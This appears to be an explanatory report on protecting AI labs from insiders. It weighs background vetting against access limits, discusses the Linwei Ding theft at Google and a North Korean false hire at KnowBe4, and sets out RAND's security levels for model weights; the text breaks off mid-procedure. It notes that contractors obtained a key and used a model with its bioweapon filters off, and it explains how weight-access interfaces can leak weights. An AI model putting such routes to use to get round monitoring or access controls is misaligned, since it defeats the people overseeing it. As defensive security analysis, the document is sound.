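# Limiting access instead of vetting: AI lab staff whose histories cannot be verified

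## Background checks, unverifiable histories and the case for limiting access

Limiting access protects secrets from the people who work with them by restricting what each member of staff can read, copy or change, whatever the employer believes about that person's character. The older method is background vetting, which checks a person's identity, record, contacts and finances before, and sometimes during, employment. AI labs have a particular reason to care about the balance between the two, because they recruit worldwide and some of their researchers have unverifiable histories. An unverifiable history is one the employer cannot confirm or refute because records are closed, missing or unreliable, and it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

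AI labs mainly risk losing model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, and they are often short enough to say aloud. An outsider has to break in to get either, while an employee may already have a password. Security staff use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages.

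Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people with false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them. In the same filing, quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), it also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. According to a workforce data firm cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI hired 22, compared with nine. These figures don't show whether anyone has become better at spotting spies.

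### What a check can find

A private employer can confirm a passport, a degree and past jobs, search published court records, and check a name against government sanctions lists. Deeper checks are harder, especially in California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 Just Security essay, a California employer that buys an investigative report on a candidate from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written authorization, and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons, co-founder of the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent foreign-influence checks, because nobody should share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns.

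US government clearance investigators look deeper. They search criminal and financial records, may interview friends and family, and give some applicants a polygraph, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The standard check alone can take months or years. Applicants also fill in a long questionnaire, the SF-86. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish notes that it covers debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which a blackmailer would want to know about. Collecting this much personal information creates another secret to protect, and Chinese state hackers later stole 22 million records from the government's personnel files.

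Neither kind of check works well across a hostile border. An American investigator cannot go from door to door in Beijing asking about a former student. A university may have lost its files, or a police registry may refuse foreign inquiries, and an honest applicant cannot supply what is missing. The problem is worse when the suspected spymaster is a state, because the state also keeps the records. A security service that sends an engineer abroad can make sure the engineer's file is clean. AI Frontiers suggests that investigators might never complete checks on a large fraction of the people a national AI project would want to hire, since by some measures nearly half of top researchers come from China. The article bases this on where researchers come from and gives no count of failed or abandoned investigations.

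Even a perfect background check at hiring also can't detect an employee who is recruited to steal later. In *Written Testimony* to the same Senate committee, Lyons (2026) described American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company that wrote control software for wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese state-backed firm Sinovel, recruited one of its employees to hand over the source code. American Superconductor lost more than a billion dollars in market value and went from over 900 employees to under 300.

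### How many researchers come from abroad

No lab publishes the national origins of its staff, so the available figures describe leading researchers in general. *Voices of Innovation* (2023), a report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used papers from 2010 to 2021 to list the 100 US-based AI researchers who published the most, the 100 who were cited the most and the 100 who ranked highest on a combined measure of the two. The lists overlapped and included 217 people in total. At least 152 of them, or 70 percent, were foreign-born or foreign-educated. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 researchers, followed by India with 14.

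That 70 percent is an imperfect guide to lab staff, because about three quarters of the 217 worked mainly at universities while they published the work. The most-cited list is a closer match, since 61 of its 100 members worked in industry. Of those 100, 69 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a category broad enough to include an American with one degree from Oxford.

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, instead counted researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports from the same data that in 2019, 31 percent of the researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China. By the 2022 conference, the two groups' combined share had risen from 58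 to 75 percent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* breaks this down as 38 percent with first degrees from China and 37 percent with first degrees from the United States. The share with a foreign first degree therefore fell from 69 to 63 percent, while the share whose early records are in China rose by 11 points.

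These figures don't measure how many researchers have unverifiable histories. Most of the foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers in the CSET sample were over 45, and many had probably moved to the United States before 2010, which leaves more than a decade of American tax, court and employment records to examine. A Canadian degree is also easy to confirm. But the figures do show that a lab would have far fewer candidates if it hired only people whose whole histories could be checked.

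### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 95 percent of hostile applicants and 98 percent of honest ones come back from a check with no adverse record. The gap is narrow because a well-prepared spy has no convictions and pays the rent on time. A clean result then multiplies the odds that an applicant is hostile by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If 1 in 400 applicants is hostile, so is about 1 in 413 of those who pass.

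An adverse record is more informative. Hostile applicants are two and a half times as likely as honest ones to have one (5 percent against 2), so finding one raises the odds that an applicant is hostile from 1 in 400 to roughly 1 in 160. That still leaves about 159 honest applicants for every hostile one among those flagged. Where records are closed to everyone, checks find nothing on hostile and honest applicants alike, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the odds do not change.

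In a hypothetical lab with made-up numbers, 5 of the 2,000 staff are spies. The lab's vetting is much better than the previous check. It catches half of the spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. This means it finds 2 or 3 spies and flags about 40 honest employees. The other 2 or 3 spies keep working there with a clean file and, probably, more trust than before.

Suppose 5 of a lab's 2,000 staff are hostile, and the lab skips vetting and gives only 50 people, picked at random, access to its most sensitive system. The expected number of hostile people in the group is 50 × 5/2,000, or 0.125, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 12 percent. If the lab also requires two of the 50 to approve each sensitive action, a theft by two conspirators needs two hostile people in the group. There are 1,225 possible pairs among 50 people, and the chance that both members of any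 given pair are hostile is (5/2,000) × (4/1,999), so the expected number of hostile pairs is about 0.006.

| Hypothetical lab: 2,000 staff, 5 hostile | Expected hostile people with access | Expected hostile pairs with access | Honest people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has access, no vetting | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Everyone vetted, all who pass have access | 2.5 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 50 random people have access, no vetting | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0 |
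| 50 random people, with vetting of those 50 | 0.06 | 0.0015 | 1 |

The top row shows why a two-person rule does little without a short list. Among 2,000 people with access there are ten hostile pairs, and a spy who can choose a partner needs only one of them. The bottom row shows that vetting only the 50 people on the short list halves the remaining risk from single insiders, as vetting everybody does, but wrongly flags one person instead of 40.

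Access limits also have a drawback that the last column doesn't include. The lab has withheld some access from about 1,945 honest people. Unlike an employee who fails a check, they keep their jobs and reputations, but some of them could have done useful work with the access they were denied.

### Limiting reach

The example reduces a person's reach, which is everything they can read, copy or change with the accounts and AI tools they use. The definition includes the tools because an engineer who runs a coding agent with access to every repository in the company can reach all of them, even those the engineer has never heard of.

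Three devices limit what any one employee can access or do. Under need-to-know, an employer grants access because a task requires it, not because of rank or general trustworthiness. Meta applies a similar rule to a building. Its Superintelligence Lab occupies premises in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit, as Constantin relays from the Financial Times. A compartment is a body of information with its own list of authorised people and barriers against everyone else, such as software permissions, locked rooms, or a rule against discussing the work at lunch. Multi-party authorization requires two or more authorised people to approve an action before it can happen. When it requires two people, it is also called dual authorization or the two-person rule.

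Whether a lab can limit access this way depends on how many staff need the sensitive material itself. Sella Nevo, lead author of a report by the research organisation RAND that set out five security levels for model weights, told AI Frontiers that most lab work would not require direct read access to the full frontier model's weights. Staff can send a model questions, test it and build products on it without being able to copy the weights. Access to ideas is harder to limit, because researchers need to know them to do their work and approval rules don't cover conversations.

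The example's small numbers also assume that the 50 people with access are chosen at random, but a hostile employee will volunteer for the sensitive project and work late to get onto it. If each hostile person is ten times as likely as an honest colleague to end up among the 50, the expected number of spies with access rises from 0.125 to about 1.2, and the expected number of hostile pairs rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.6. The short list still exposes the project to fewer spies than open access would, but by a factor of four instead of forty.

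The 0.006 figure also assumes that hostility is fixed before the list exists. One insider on the list can bribe or threaten another, so the number who were hostile at the start no longer determines the risk. An insider may not even need an accomplice, because a busy colleague might approve a plausible request without reading it. That approval still counts, so the risk is again that of a single spy, 0.125 in the random case. Two-person approval therefore protects the lab only to the extent that the second person pays attention and understands the request. Assigning the approver, instead of letting the requester choose one, helps against conspiracy but not inattention.

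People can also get around access limits. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the engineer had joined in July 2025 and was not authorized to attend the room's meetings, which often dealt with confidential research. Cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, and the company found the device about two days after it was installed. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, correctly restricting who could attend the meetings did not keep the microphone out, and detecting the breach depended on a search of the room and camera footage.

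### Replace vetting, grade it, or exclude

A lab could accept the arithmetic and drop history checks altogether. It would treat every employee as possibly hostile and rely on short access lists, joint approval and monitoring. This has an appeal beyond security, because a researcher from Tehran and one from Toronto would get the same access for the same task. But Aschenbrenner, whose proposals come below, does not go that far, and neither do Just Security or Anthropic. Nevo says that few people need the weights, which is the best premise for dropping checks, but does not conclude that labs should drop them. A good reason to hesitate is that each of the failures above concerns the few people who remain on the list, and even a mediocre check on them removes some risk with little effort.

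The opposite course is to exclude people by nationality. According to reporting by The Information, cited by Just Security, Trump administration officials suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from accessing frontier models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. That same month, an export-control order briefly cut off Anthropic's own foreign staff from two models. One practical advantage of using nationality rather than life history is that an employer can usually verify it. But nationality is a poor guide to hostility. Excluding foreigners would shut out thousands of honest people to remove a few dangerous ones, and it would miss any citizen whom a foreign intelligence service recruits or blackmails.

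Exclusion would also send skilled researchers abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Only ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. These figures don't settle the security question, because staying in a country doesn't prove loyalty to it, but they show how much American research a ban would put at risk. Suspicion affects researchers even without a ban. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The survey followed a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed.

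Full government clearance judges people individually rather than by citizenship. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important algorithmic secrets, with "basically no background-checking", and that a stranger could learn some of those secrets at a San Francisco party. The immediate remedy resembles the bottom row of the table. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and a lab can vet, silo and closely monitor that many.

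For the systems expected later, Aschenbrenner asked for far more: security clearances with regular integrity testing, constant monitoring, reduced freedom to leave, research inside rooms built for classified work, data centres cut off from outside networks, and sign-off by several people before anyone runs any code. He argued that only the state can do this, because it has the authority to vet people intensively and can threaten them with prison for leaking, while private companies can do neither. He accepted that these measures might slow research, but thought America would do better to work at 90 percent of its pace and keep its lead than to run at full speed and have everything stolen. A single lab will not choose the slower pace by itself, since it would fall behind rivals that did not slow down.

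Much of the argument rests on that comparison, which is weaker than it looks because it sets a modest slowdown against total loss, when the likely outcomes of both lax and strict security lie somewhere in between. It also assumes the staff would stay. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead. Requiring clearance brings back the original problem of unverifiable histories, because government investigators can't open foreign archives either. The 2024 account of the labs is dated. Constantin reports that Anthropic has since told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

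A graded system falls between these, with deeper checks for people who have more access. In the fullest version, published in Just Security, most employees would need only a check of their status and of government lists, so people who don't handle dangerous material wouldn't have to disclose their private lives to their employer. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons or hacking, would face a review of their substantive contacts with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing dealings with a government's agents. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, criteria such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and continuous vetting after hiring.

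The top grade needs information that companies lack, and the government has offered to help. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*, from Crowell & Moring, says these partnerships may include assistance with personnel vetting. Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would ease the conflict with California's disclosure rules, but the lab would be expected to refuse someone a role on evidence that neither it nor the researcher could examine. The agencies may also have little to add about a researcher whose records American investigators cannot access either.

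## Two insiders who passed screening: Linwei Ding at Google and a false hire at KnowBe4

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023. In July 2024 KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker who was using a stolen American identity, and reported that it had lost no data. Both people got through hiring, but Ding had been at Google for three years and had wide access when he began copying, while the KnowBe4 hire had only just started and could open very little. The cases suggest that limiting access may reduce the damage when screening lets the wrong person in, although access was not the only difference between them.

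### Ding's job and the files he took

Ding started at Google in May 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he worked on the software platform that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, where Google and its cloud customers train large AI models. His task was to write software that efficiently ran graphics processing units (GPUs), AI chips that Google buys from another company. Google authorised him to read confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software and the AI models they supported.

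The indictment doesn't mention a background check, and it doesn't allege that Ding planned to steal anything when he joined. Prosecutors dated the first upload to 21 May 2022. About three weeks later, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, sent Ding emails showing that the company had offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding kept copying files to a personal cloud account until 2 May 2023. By the end of that month he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He didn't tell Google about either company.

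Prosecutors said Ding took 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They charged 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The trade-secret material ran to more than 2,000 pages, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. When the Department of Justice announced the case in March 2024, it alleged only that Ding had taken more than 500 files, so the known loss more than doubled after his arrest.

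The material Ding was charged with stealing consisted of designs and specifications for the machines that train models, and included no model weights. It is closer to algorithmic insights than to weights, except that Ding took it as documents and not in his head.

### Which files his job required

Need-to-know rules can only withhold information that a person's work doesn't require. Google could not have kept the designs of its GPU software from Linwei Ding, because his job was to write that software.

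The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories. Two cover GPU machines and their software. Three cover tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs itself. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data between machines at high speed. No public document links the 105 files to Ding's assignments, so the last column of the table below is an inference from his job description.

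| Material | Categories | Link to writing GPU software | Could need-to-know have withheld it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU software | 1 | Ding's own work | No |
| GPU machines and systems | 1 | The hardware his software ran on | Probably not |
| Network card and its software | 2 | Google uses the card to improve its GPU products | Perhaps in part |
| TPU chips, machines and software | 3 | A different chip, in the same data centres | Probably, at least in part |

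On this reading, a strict rule would have kept much of the TPU material from Ding, including the chip's instruction sets and internal specifications, but he would still have had documents that a competitor would want. An engineer could also object that people who write software for one chip learn a lot from how colleagues handled another. Prosecutors didn't publish the number of documents in each category, so nobody outside the case can say what share of the theft narrower access would have prevented.

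It is also unclear how narrow the access was at the time. According to the indictment, Google restricted all seven categories to employees whose duties related to the subject. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also said that some had no confidentiality notice and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

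Both accounts could be partly right, since the claim covers only "many" of the documents, and Google may have guarded others closely. The law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The jury accepted that Google had done so when it convicted Ding on all seven theft counts, but the verdict doesn't settle how closely Google guarded the files, because reasonable measures can fall far short of need-to-know access. If 160,000 people could open even a few of these files, Google had no real access list for them. At the invented rate of 1 hostile person in 400 from the earlier example, 400 of those people would be hostile.

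### Nineteen months before anyone noticed

Google logged employees' file transfers, ran a system meant to catch data leaving the company, and automatically limited network access for staff who travelled to certain countries, including China. Ding's uploads still went unnoticed for the year he was making them and for almost eight months afterward.

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected the upload, and by 8 December an investigator was questioning him. Ding said that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but he didn't mention the thousand files he had taken earlier. He resigned on 26 December.

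Google suspended his access and searched his past network activity only after learning, around 29 December, that he had presented Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing five weeks before. The search revealed the earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The records that exposed him therefore existed on 8 December, when Google already had reason to look at them. According to the trial evidence that the Department of Justice summarised, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned. Google could not control files in a personal account by then, but if it had searched its logs at once instead of three weeks later, it could have called the FBI before he made another copy.

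### Verdict, sentence and motive

On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending the theft to benefit a foreign government or knowing that it will. The theft convictions stand, but in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

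Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

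In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Judge Chhabria described "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming. Ding cited Chinese policy to investors and applied to a state-sponsored talent programme, but not until late 2023, months after the main uploads. A counterintelligence interviewer in 2019 would have looked for a foreign handler, and the court found no proof that he had one even in 2022. The ambition to run a company is too common in Silicon Valley for any lab to screen out.

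The two sides also disagreed about how much the files were worth. Prosecutors argued that the files would let a rival skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google ten years. An expert witness testified that nobody could reproduce Google's technology from the documents, though competitors would value some of the information (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). The defence maintained that Ding never used, transferred or sold the files. It argued in a sentencing memo that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*).

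Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding in court, but it is worrying for employers. If a disorganised thief could take documents unnoticed for almost a year, a trained one with the same access could probably do at least as well.

### The false hire at KnowBe4

KnowBe4 was hiring a software engineer for its internal IT team working on AI. Sjouwerman (2024), the company's founder and then chief executive, wrote in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* that it advertised the job, held interviews, ran background checks and verified references. The person it hired was a North Korean who had taken a real US citizen's identity and sat through several rounds of video interviews, according to KnowBe4's *North Korean Fake IT Worker FAQ* (2024).

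A background check looks up the history attached to a name, and it can be accurate without establishing who is using the name. The KnowBe4 applicant's records were American and open to inspection, but they belonged to someone else. A lab that simply preferred candidates with checkable histories would have ranked this applicant above an honest researcher whose university had lost its files.

By KnowBe4's account, the damage was small. Sjouwerman wrote that nobody gained illegal access to KnowBe4's systems and that the company lost no data. One reason was that new employees start in "a highly restricted area" without access to production systems, the live systems that a company and its customers depend on, according to ITPro's *Cyber firm KnowBe4 unknowingly hired a North Korean hacker*. Another was that the company detected the worker very quickly, according to its later white paper, *North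 Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere*, which added that "in some ways, we were lucky".

This account comes entirely from KnowBe4. The company sells security training, so it has a commercial interest in a story where its controls worked, and it holds the access logs and other details an outsider would need to judge the claim. But it also volunteered an embarrassing mistake that it could probably have kept quiet. The account is credible on the main facts. It is weaker evidence of how much the access limits contributed, because the company credits both the limits and the quick detection and cannot show what would have happened with only one of them.

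### How often identity checks fail

More than 300 companies have fallen for schemes like the one at KnowBe4, at a cost of $17 million, according to figures from the US attorney's office in the District of Columbia reported in ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*. The article also cites Google's threat intelligence group as reporting a shift towards European employers. KnowBe4's white paper says it is likely that thousands of organisations worldwide are hiring North Korean IT workers by accident, but this estimate comes from a company that sells training against the problem.

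The official count of victims doesn't show how often employers' checks fail, because nobody knows how many attempts were made. If 300 false hires came from 3,000 attempts, the checks missed one in ten, and if they came from 30,000, the checks missed one in a hundred. The count also leaves out impostors who are still at work. It does show that KnowBe4 was not an isolated case. *KnowBe4 Interviews a Fake North Korean Employee* (Grimes, 2025) reports that North Koreans with false identities were still applying for the company's remote jobs months after it publicised the case.

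The cost works out to no more than about $57,000 per company, which looks more like several months of a remote worker's pay than the price of a stolen product. Many of these workers may mainly want the salary. If the one at KnowBe4 did, the fact that no data was lost is weaker evidence that the access limits worked, since the worker may not have tried hard to get around them.

The figures make Anthropic's warning to investors about applicants with false identities easier to believe, but they are weak evidence of how exposed AI labs are. A lab that hires a well-known researcher can check with former supervisors and co-authors who have met the person, and an impostor would struggle to imitate someone whose talks are on video. The risk is greater in remote contract work and junior engineering posts, where the employer may never meet the worker.

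### What other safeguards would have changed

Ding had wide access and Google took 19 months to notice, whereas the KnowBe4 hire had narrow access and the company noticed quickly. Either difference might explain why Google lost files and KnowBe4 reported no loss. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case where someone with narrow access stayed hidden for a year, or where an employer caught someone with wide access at once.

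Google's December episode comes close to the latter. Ding had the same job and the same wide access. This time the company confronted him within six days, but confidential files had already left the network. Quick detection therefore limits a theft but doesn't prevent it, at least when the thief can already open the files.

Better vetting would have made the most difference at KnowBe4. The company needed to confirm that the person on the screen was the person in the records, and a meeting with an official before the first day might have been enough. Another warning sign, according to ITPro, is a new employee asking the company to send the work computer to an address that turns out to house many such machines. These checks don't depend on foreign archives, so a lab can confirm a researcher's identity even when it can't confirm what they did ten years ago.

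Nothing on the public record suggests that a deeper check on Ding in 2019 would have found anything. There was more to find during his employment. He spent almost five months in China from October 2022, joined investor meetings for Rongshu that December, and by the following April its chief executive was introducing him to potential investors as chief technology officer. His contract barred him from outside work that competed with Google's business.

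Ding took the trade secrets in two batches, roughly 50 documents in 2022 and the rest in 2023, according to prosecutors' opening statement in Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). If Google had discovered the Rongshu connection at the end of 2022 and stopped him then, it would have protected about half of the 105 documents. To find out in time, though, Google would have had to investigate its employees' private business dealings abroad, which would intrude on thousands of people who have no such dealings.

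Narrower access would have worked from the first day without requiring suspicion of anyone. It would have kept Ding from some or most of the TPU files, but not the GPU files. At KnowBe4, the false hire's access was already so limited that little more could have been removed.

Joint approval suits the Ding case poorly if it applies to reading documents. He copied 1,255 documents in 346 days, or between three and four a day. An engineer who reads at that rate for honest reasons would need a colleague's signature several times a day, and the colleague would soon sign without checking. The rule makes more sense when files leave the company, because an honest engineer rarely needs to send them out. But no colleague had a good reason to approve a transfer of chip designs to a personal account, so the system could block such transfers just as well without a second person.

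At Ding's request, a former intern of his helped disguise his absence from the office while he was in China. There is no sign in Bloomberg's reports that the intern knew about the theft. Where access requests need a second person's approval, someone who does a favour like that for a former supervisor might also approve his request without asking many questions.

Better monitoring could have prevented the most loss at Google with the least new restriction, since the company was already collecting the records. If Google had noticed Ding's first uploads in May 2022 as quickly as it noticed those of December 2023, he would have taken about 22 documents in six days, at his average rate, instead of 1,255 in a year. The true number could be higher or lower because he worked in bursts. Searching his whole history after the first alert in December 2023 would also have taken very little effort, and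 it would have exposed him three weeks sooner. Monitoring is also half of KnowBe4's own explanation of what happened with its false hire.

These estimates probably overstate how well detection works. Both cases became public because an employer eventually caught someone, so the thefts that are hardest to detect are missing from the record. Neither case involved model weights. KnowBe4 is also not an AI lab, and it may be much easier to start a new hire there with little access than to do the same with a researcher hired to improve a lab's newest model.

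### Restricting new staff

KnowBe4's rule that everyone starts with little access is attractive to employers who can't check their recruits' histories, because it applies to every new hire and gives the employer time to notice a problem before that person can do much harm. It works best against insiders who are hostile or fraudulent from the day they arrive, as the impostors behind the 300 cases were.

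Probation does nothing about someone who turns against the lab later, because good conduct during it is no better a guide than a clean background check to what someone will do in year three. Ding's first upload came three years into the job, long after any reasonable probation would have ended. A lab that widened access after one year of good conduct would have given him full access in May 2020, two years before he took any files.

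Need-to-know reduces that problem if each permission ends with its task. Under such a rule, Ding in 2022 would have had access only to what his current GPU project needed. That would still have included some of the documents he took, but he would have lost access to old projects' files as he moved on. The rule burdens honest staff, who must request access again each time their work changes, and whoever has to decide what that work requires.

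## Model weights: few authorised staff, joint approval and capped outbound traffic

A need-to-know rule could not have kept Ding from the designs of his own software, but it suits model weights better because few researchers need to copy them. Researchers can even train a model further or study its behaviour through a server that keeps the weights and sends back only results.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out the framework that labs and their critics still refer to. It drew on interviews with 32 people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. The report concentrates on weights partly because they are easier to protect than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a lab can keep them on a few servers and notice when a large amount of data moves. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, is harder to protect because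 an engineer can memorise it and many more people need to know it.

Weights are also worth protecting because a rival that steals them avoids nearly the whole cost of developing the model. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

### Four tiers of access

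RAND doesn't arrange its advice as a ladder, but its rules for SL3, the level meant to stop insiders, fit one with four tiers.

| Tier | What the person can do | What a thief could take | Limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Send text and read the answers | Answers only | Open to staff and customers, with a cap on each account's use |
| Run approved jobs | Train or study the model through a restricted interface | Small amounts of output | 100 people for free-form code with capped output |
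| Change the code that touches weights | Edit the software that enforces the other limits | Everything, if a change opens a hole | Two approvals and a security review |
| Move or decrypt weights | Copy the file to another server | The whole model | 20 people, with several approvals for each copy |

An incident at Anthropic shows how much the bottom tier matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, which they used outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, so the contractors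 couldn't keep using the model once the key stopped working, though they could still have done harm with the answers they already had.

At the second tier, the lab has to let researchers work on the weights without being able to read them. For training, RAND suggests an interface that keeps the weights on the server and has two functions. A researcher sends in data and gets back the model's final output, then sends in a correction and gets back only how that correction bears on the input.

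Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. If a function returns one weight at a time, someone can call it repeatedly to get the whole model. An engineer can also extract the weights through a function that accepts any loss function (the score that training tries to reduce). The security team therefore has to work out what a function would reveal after millions of calls, which is harder than checking whether it copies the file.

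RAND offers two other options for researchers who need more freedom. They can run any code on a server that releases very little data, or they can work directly on the weights in a room with no outside connections, which no electronic device may enter or leave. RAND would let 50 people use such a room. These restrictions would be especially hard on interpretability researchers, who study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. Much of their popular software needs full access to the weights, so they would have to rebuild their tools or work in the room.

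A third-tier engineer who can change the interface without anyone else's approval can add a function that releases the weights, and so has the powers of the top tier without being on its list. The same is true of a coding agent working with that engineer's permissions. This is why RAND insists that nobody be able to bypass joint approval of such code, whether by forcing a change through or by editing the files directly.

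### What RAND asks at each level

The five levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 also does everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Storage of weights | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted, with a log of who gets access | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Only on servers, never on laptops | Regular training and fake phishing emails |
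| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few central locations behind restricted interfaces | Background checks for all, and screening every six months for people with access to weights |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Separate hardware with a physical limit on outbound data | Stricter monitoring, and occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output weights | Nobody works on the system alone, and key staff get personal protection |

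SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL4, RAND recommends that people with direct access to weights go through a programme similar to the US one that checks the reliability of nuclear weapons staff. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A later draft standard sorts the staff at that level into tiers.

The best-known plan for limiting access to weights still vets staff, and does so more closely as their access grows. Experts' estimates of attackers' chances of success help explain why. The experts gave a criminal syndicate or similar group a 60 to 80 percent chance of bribing or otherwise winning over an insider at a typical target, but at most a 20 percent chance of getting its own candidate hired. They gave leading state hackers a 40 to 60 percent chance of placing a candidate, and the most capable states a better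 than 80 percent chance with either method. These figures are rounded averages of opinions, and nobody has measured the real rates.

If the estimates are roughly right, checks at hiring address the less promising route for every attacker except the top states. Screening every six months does more to counter bribery, and unverifiable histories weaken it less because it mostly examines what happened after the person joined. It is less likely to reveal threats against an employee's parents abroad.

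The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some said that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. In the earlier hypothetical lab, with 5 hostile people among 2,000, a random list of 100 would contain 0.25 hostile people on average and a list of 20 would contain 0.05. The shorter list is safer by this measure but leaves fewer people to fix a fault at night. RAND points out that better interfaces ease this trade-off because fewer people then need the file.

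### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer needs to copy a new model's weights to a second data centre. The steps below combine the system Anthropic described in May 2025 with RAND's rules for copies and logs. Neither source specifies how to choose the approver or exactly what the approver should see, so this report adds those details as precautions.

1. The engineer signs in with a physical security key, a small device that a hacker with a stolen password doesn't have. The request names the model, the destination and the number of copies.
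2. The engineer states why the job needs the weights themselves.
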